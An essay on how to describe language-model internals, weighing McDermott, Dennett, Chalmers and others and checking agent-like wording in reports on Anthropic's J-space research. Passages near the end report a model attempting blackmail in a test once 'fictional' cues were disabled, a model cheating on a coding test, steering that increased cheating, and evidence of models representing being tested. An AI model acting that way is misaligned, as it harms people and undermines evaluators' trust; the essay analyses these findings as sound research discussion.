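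*Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* describes an experiment in which researchers inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread," into a model's response and then asked the model about it. The model described the word as an accident. When the researchers also injected a representation of bread into the activations from before the word appeared, the model described the word as intentional. According to the paper, this suggests that the model uses its earlier activations, and not only the text, to determine whether it was responsible for a word. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly.

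The success rate that people usually quote comes from a different test, in which the models had to notice that someone had injected a concept, so it doesn't measure how often a model is right about what it intended. Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’* reports that Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials in that test, and that less sophisticated models did much worse.

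Although a model generates each response separately, it computes the same activations when it processes the same text again, so its later answers can draw on them. This addresses one reader's doubt that the experiment could work as described. The method is still odd, because the researchers had written "bread" themselves, so the model was wrong when it accepted the word as its own. Its answer depended on the altered activations rather than on who had chosen the word. Searle's hypnotised man is also sincere but wrong when he says he is looking for his watch.

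A simpler explanation is that the injection made bread seem relevant to the conversation, and the model then answered as someone who had been talking about bread would. This explanation allows the earlier activations to matter, as Lindsey says they do, but it doesn't require the model to have stored an intention or looked one up.

Even if the model does check what was in its activations, having something in mind isn't the same as intending to say it. A man who is worrying about his sister may call his wife by his sister's name, but he would say he didn't mean to. To find out whether a model can make this distinction, researchers could tell it to think about bread while it copies an unrelated sentence, and then insert "bread" into the copy. A model that keeps track of its intentions should deny that it meant to write the word, even though it had been thinking about bread.

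## Which words to use

A researcher who has found features that suppress a refusal has to choose words to describe them. Since the 1970s, computer scientists and philosophers have proposed policies for such descriptions, from avoiding agent-like words to using them literally. The policies are meant to prevent different mistakes, so an argument for one isn't always an argument against the others.

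### Names that promise too much

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) warned AI researchers that naming a routine "UNDERSTAND" proves nothing about what it does. A programmer who does this may mislead many people, especially himself. McDermott advised him to call the routine "G0034" instead and see whether he could still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding. McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics", and levon003 (2023) describes how the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell later used the phrase for one of the fallacies about AI she identified.

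*Truly Part of You* (Read the Sequences) discusses another of his examples, a program that stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind by linking the label HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND. If the programmer renames the second label G1073, the link looks much less like knowledge, because all the meaning came from the English words.

McDermott's test also works on features. Suppose we rename Haiku's "can't answer" features F1 and its known-answer features F2. F1 is active by default on questions to the assistant and makes an apology more likely, while F2 is active on familiar names and suppresses F1. This description still covers most of what the experiments found, so the finding didn't depend on the labels. But it gives us no reason to use the word "decided".

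Interpretability researchers are in a better position than McDermott's programmers because they see when a feature is active before they name it. The label therefore describes a finding, though the finding may be ambiguous. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) gives the example of a feature labelled "sycophancy", which is active when a Claude model flatters its user. Someone can flatter people without having the concept of flattery, so the feature may correspond to a trait of the model's behaviour rather than to something the model represents.

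The computer scientist Murray Shanahan recommends restraint in using words like "knows" and "thinks" for whole models in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). When a model continues "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", people say that it knows who walked on the Moon. Shanahan thinks the user has really asked which words are likely to come next, given how words are distributed in a vast body of human text. He also thinks that knowing something involves being able to check it against the world, which a bare language model can't do. He accepts casual talk about what a watch or a phone "thinks" because nobody takes it seriously, but chatbots are fluent enough that people do take such talk about them seriously.

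He describes the model's task accurately but leaves open how the model performs it. A model could find the most likely words by representing who walked on the Moon, much as Haiku gets from "Dallas" to "Austin" through "Texas". His point about checking is stronger, though it applies less to a model that can use a camera or search the web.

Restraint also has no obvious stopping point, because "attention", "memory" and "prediction" are borrowed words too, and a paper that replaced them all with codes would be unreadable. McDermott can reply that the codes are a test for the programmer to try in private, and that the suggestive name can go back in if the claim still looks impressive without it.

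### Words that help with prediction

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", was more permissive. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he argued that saying a machine believes something is legitimate when it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. He was willing to say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold. This isn't much use, since people can understand a thermostat without it, but he thought simple cases help show what such statements mean.

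Daniel Dennett's version of this idea is the intentional stance. In practice, someone playing against a chess program assumes that it knows the rules and wants to win, and predicts its next move by working out the best one. She could instead try to predict the move from the physics of the chip or the design of the program. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour people can predict reliably and in detail by attributing beliefs and desires to it really has them, because there is nothing more to having them. He adds that a being who predicted everything from physics would miss a real pattern, since very different physical events can all count as defending the queen.

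Dennett's argument can apply to parts of a model, but it usually gets weaker as the parts get smaller. Nobody can work out a model's answers by hand from billions of weights, so describing the whole model in terms of beliefs and goals saves a lot of work. A small circuit, however, often has a causal description that fits in a sentence. For example, Haiku's "can't answer" features can be described intentionally, as trying to stop it from guessing, or causally, as active unless a familiar name suppresses them. Both descriptions predict the apology about Michael Batkin. But the intentional description also suggests that the features will stay active when Haiku is asked about Andrej Karpathy's papers, while the causal one suggests that his familiar name will suppress them. It did suppress them, so here the causal description is both short and the better predictor. The intentional stance is more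 useful for a larger part, such as the planning machinery of the Sokoban network, where knowing which box it is heading for lets us predict many moves at once.

A critic will object that a useful description can be false, as when sailors navigated for centuries by treating the stars as points on a rotating sphere. Dennett would reply that astronomers can discover what the stars are really doing, whereas beliefs consist in the pattern that the stance picks out. Interpretability makes this reply harder to accept. Haiku explained that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the one, but its circuits show that it didn't. Chalmers groups Dennett with philosophers who interpret a system from its behaviour alone, and says that theories that also use facts about its internals have gradually replaced theirs. A defender of the stance could use those facts too, because "if researchers suppress these features,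 the model will apologise" is also a prediction.

### Taking the words literally

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the fully literal use of agent-like words for chatbots. They infer a chatbot's beliefs and intentions from the fact that it answers questions. Their best argument is that people apply these words to one another in the same way. We say that a colleague knows the way to the station without examining her neurons. So discovering that a model "only" predicts tokens doesn't show that it knows nothing, any more than discovering that neurons "only" exchange chemicals shows that the colleague knows nothing.

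Critics often deny that language models believe anything because the models make many mistakes. Chalmers answers that people make many mistakes too. He thinks a wrong answer that stays the same however the question is worded suggests a false belief. If the answer changes with the wording, the model seems to make different judgments at different times.

The drawback of Cappelen and Dever's policy is that it doesn't let people accept some of these words and reject others. Anyone who accepts that a model answers questions also has to accept that it has intentions, although there is little evidence that anything in a model resists reconsideration as an intention does. Cappelen and Dever can reply that a person's intention needn't correspond to a single internal state either, so researchers may be looking for the wrong thing. That reply is reasonable, but a model's internals must still matter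 in some cases. If a chatbot turned out to retrieve every reply from a huge table of stored conversations, most people would stop saying that it had worked anything out.

Their argument is also about whole systems, so it doesn't show that a circuit in Haiku literally decides to answer. Carrie Figdor defends using such words literally for parts, but with a separate argument based on shared mathematical models.

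### Qualified words

Chalmers wants to keep the structure of psychological explanation without assuming that machines have minds. Philosophers call belief, desire and supposition propositional attitudes because each is an attitude to a proposition, such as "it is hot outside". Chalmers argues that knowing which concepts are active isn't enough to understand an AI system. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The attitude also matters, because a system that represents a war could have the war as a goal or believe that one has started.

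He therefore proposes "thought logging", in which a second system would record the first system's attitudes as they change. His example is a chess program whose log contains the goal of winning, a judgment with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. He suggests that a network would hold active judgments in its activations and stored beliefs in its weights. No current method comes close to producing a full log. For instance, a researcher using probes for whole propositions must specify in advance what to look for.

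Chalmers would avoid disputes about minds by logging generalized propositional attitudes, which needn't be mental states. A thermostat, for example, plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal, even if it doesn't believe or want anything. Researchers can likewise speak of a language model's "models", "goals" and "probabilities" instead of its "beliefs", "desires" and "confidence".

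If a thermostat has goals, readers learn very little from "the model has a goal." Chalmers admits that someone still has to define the conditions for each attitude and work out what it explains. Until then, readers mostly learn from a generalized attitude what the writer isn't claiming. A good qualifier should also make clear what would show the sentence to be false. Sellars asked much the same of a commentary on a model.

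Chalmers describes how researchers altered one middle layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, which suggests a change in something like a belief. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". A writer who says that the model "believes, in a generalized sense," that the tower is in Rome should say whether this definition of belief requires the model to complete that prompt correctly. The claim is false if it does. Otherwise, readers know not to expect the model to use the information in both directions.

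Eric Schwitzgebel's "belief*" is a narrower term. Chalmers describes it as a re-engineered version of belief, designed to set aside questions about consciousness. The asterisk is better than quotation marks around "believes" because it has a definition, so readers can tell which question the writer is leaving open. A writer who uses "belief*" still needs the same evidence about truth, consistency and use as one who writes "belief".

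Anthropic has popularised a third qualifier, "functional". *The Anthropic Problem*, by The AI Psychologist, describes the company's 2026 paper *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, which studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, had Claude write stories about characters who felt each one, and recorded the activation patterns. They found the same patterns in Claude's own conversations. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model cheat more, and weakening it made the model cheat less.

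Here "functional" does commit researchers to a claim about behaviour. If changing the pattern had made no difference to what Claude did, the claim that it has "functional desperation" would have been hard to defend. But the blog The AI Psychologist objects to the label, arguing that training punished failure, so the model learned to avoid it, and that this avoidance is the pattern that grows stronger during an impossible programming task. It also argues that researchers who start from 171 human words can only find states that match those words.

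The second complaint is fair, since the list would not have included a state with no name in English. The first is less convincing, because the researchers found the pattern in stories about desperate characters, and a learned response to the model's own failures wouldn't by itself explain why the pattern is active there. The blog's alternative, "closer to a trauma response", also comes from human psychology and implies at least as much as "desperation" does.

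The steering results can't show which label is better, because both predict more cheating. A test would need a case where their predictions differ. For example, researchers could give a model one task that it will probably fail but where nothing is at stake, and another where the user urgently needs help but failure is unlikely. If the pattern mainly tracks failure, it should be stronger in the first task. The word "functional" is informative only to the extent that the writer specifies the function, and "desperation" suggests a richer function than the cheating experiment tested.

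### How wording affects readers

Anthropomorphic wording, which describes something non-human as if it were human, has become more common in AI research. Myra Cheng and colleagues measured this in *AnthroScore* (2024). Their method hides the name of a system in a sentence, such as "the model" in "the model decides to refuse", and uses a language model to calculate how likely different pronouns are in the gap:

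score = log [P("he", "she" and so on) / P("it")]

A positive score means the rest of the sentence makes the hidden thing sound like a person. Scores rose steadily across 15 years of research papers, and papers about language models had the highest. News headlines scored higher than the papers they reported on. The scores don't show whether a word is justified, because "the model decides" gets the same score whether or not the model decides anything.

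Experiments on how anthropomorphic wording affects readers have had mixed results. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Nanna Inie and colleagues gave 954 people descriptions of invented AI products, in either anthropomorphic or plainer wording. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products with anthropomorphic descriptions, although the effect seemed to depend on the product and the kind of wording. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), Michelle Cohn and colleagues compared a chatbot calling itself "I" with one calling itself "the system". Using "I" made people rate its information as more accurate in only one of the settings tested, while adding a voice had a clearer effect. Neither experiment tested descriptions of what happens inside a network, which most readers can't compare with any experience of their own.

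Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) focuses more on laws than on trust. A law that describes an AI system as "making a decision" blurs the line between producing an output and choosing to act on it. People choose the training data, the thresholds and the setting in which a system operates, so Brookings wants statutes to reserve "decide" for the human or institutional act that has legal or material effects. Systems would "detect", "classify", "score" or "rank" instead. In place of "AI verifies identity", a statute could name the contractor that runs a face-matching program, the developer that trained it and the thresholds that apply. Vague verbs are also a problem in contracts, where requiring a system to "see an apple" is less useful than stating the image conditions and the acceptable error rate.

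This is a good argument for laws and contracts, and it holds even if some AI systems do decide things. An employer can be responsible for an employee's decision, so a company could be responsible for a model's. But changing the verb isn't enough, because "the system scored the application" leaves out the people involved just as much as "the system decided on the application" does. Naming who chose the threshold helps. Brookings also says that human-like framing increases trust, but the causal evidence it mentions is about features such as realistic voices and named personas, not verbs in a technical report.

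The dispute became public in July 2026, when Anthropic announced its research on the J-space, the set of words that a model is ready to say. The Free Press' *AI Isn’t Human. Stop Talking About It Like It Is* complains that Anthropic's wording alarmed people by making Claude sound alive. Bergmann (2026) writes in *What Anthropic’s J-space research means for the future of AI* that both supporters and critics often thought Anthropic was claiming that its models are conscious, although it had only drawn an analogy.

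Will Douglas Heaven, senior editor at MIT Technology Review, discusses the choice of words in an interview for the magazine's newsletter The Algorithm, *What Anthropic’s latest AI discovery does—and doesn’t—show* (2026). He dislikes brain-like terms because they can suggest that models are more capable than they are and lead people to make bad assumptions about how models will behave. But he sees no good alternative vocabulary, and he understands why people use "think" as shorthand. Anthropic told The Algorithm that its analogies with the brain had led to many predictions about the J-space that weren't obvious and turned out to be true, but that it didn't claim a perfect correspondence.

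Anthropic's answer is a good defence of using the analogy to design experiments, but a weaker defence of using it in a public announcement, where readers can't tell which parts of the analogy the experiments tested. In *Anthropic found a hidden space where Claude puzzles over concepts*, Heaven adds the disclaimer "If Claude were a person (which it is not)" before saying that the hidden words reveal what is on Claude's mind. The disclaimer makes clear that the comparison is figurative, but doesn't explain how Claude resembles a person.

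### What mechanical wording can hide

The Free Press describes the finding in more mechanical terms, saying that Claude has "code it can target and deploy". Its example is a "chunk of numbers" for Mars that the model may use to answer that the fourth planet is red. This wording is calmer than Anthropic's but no more accurate, because the J-space consists of patterns of activation, not code, and "target and deploy" describes an agent choosing its tools.

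Even an accurate mechanical description can leave out something important. Chalmers accepts that an AI system's algorithm could in principle explain everything the system does, and that this kind of explanation would often predict better than one based on goals and beliefs. But it would be hard for people to follow, wouldn't give the system's reasons, and could miss generalizations. He doesn't think either kind of explanation should replace the other.

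Agent-like words can help a reader see what a result implies for other cases. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a chance to blackmail a supervisor, and words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space as the model read the emails. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* reports that when researchers disabled these cues, the model tried blackmail in some runs. A list of the activations before and after would be accurate, but an engineer who read only the list might not see that good behaviour in an obviously artificial test may not carry over to real work. The sentence "the model behaves better when it treats the situation as fictional" makes that risk easier to see.

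A description can capture a generalization without using psychological words. Anthropic wrote that when Claude is asked for the opposite of "small" in several languages, shared features for smallness and oppositeness "activate, and trigger a concept of largeness", which the model then expresses in the language of the question. From this description, a reader can predict what will happen in other languages and identify the parts involved and their effects. It is easy to see what the description means and how to test it, though a strict reader might object that features trigger other features, not concepts.

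### Three sentences reworded

Reports on the J-space contain several sentences whose agent-like words can be checked against the experiments behind them.

In the announcement that troubled The Free Press, Anthropic wrote that Claude could "silently perform reasoning steps in its head". The grammatical subject is the whole model, though the experiments concern what happens before it gives a single answer. "In its head" is figurative, and the most charitable reading of "perform reasoning steps" is functional, meaning that the model computes something on the way to its answer and uses it. The "spider" and "ant" swaps support this reading, as does an experiment in which replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the continent, the currency and the language. One swap changed all four answers, which suggests that the model was drawing on a common representation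 of the country. These experiments don't test whether Claude takes one step to support the next, as Boghossian's condition requires. The strongest wording they support is "On many questions, Claude computes an intermediate result that it doesn't write down, and uses it to produce its answer." A writer could keep the word "reasoning" by adding that it means no more than this.

Anthropic also wrote that researchers can "catch Claude privately noticing that it's being tested". The subject is again the whole model, but "noticing" needs more evidence than the previous example did. A person notices that she is being tested only if she is being tested and takes this to be true, so the word implies a judgment. The evidence comes from the blackmail scenario, where disabling the cues changed what the model did in some runs, so they were more than a by-product. However, the lens shows separate words,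 not how they fit together, and a model can represent a story as fictional without representing itself as the subject of a test. "Privately" suggests that Claude was keeping something back, but the readings show only that the words weren't in its output. A careful writer could say, "As Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the emails, it represents something about the scenario as fake or fictional, and in some runs this keeps it from attempting blackmail." To justify "noticing that it's being tested", researchers would need to show that the model responds differently to a test and to a piece of fiction that isn't a test. They would also need to vary the evidence and the stakes separately, as Friedman and Duede recommend, to show that the model takes the test to be real.

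The third sentence is Heaven's, from The Algorithm: Claude "decided to cheat on a coding test when the word 'panic' appeared." "Decided" sounds literal here because the sentence describes a test-taker giving in to pressure. "When" could mean only that the two events happened at about the same time, but most readers will assume that the panic led to the cheating. Heaven describes a word in the J-space and a model that cheated, but he doesn't mention an experiment that suppressed "panic". The emotion study did change behaviour by changing a pattern for desperation, which makes a causal link plausible here, but it used a different pattern and method, so it doesn't establish one. The example also doesn't show that the model chose between cheating and continuing honestly rather than drifting into a shortcut. It supports a weaker sentence: "Claude cheated on a coding test, and around that time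 its activations made it more likely to say 'panic'." If suppressing "panic" reliably reduced the cheating, the writer could say that the state contributed to it. "Decided" would require evidence that the model had both options open and then settled on one, such as a point after which suppressing "panic" no longer made a difference.
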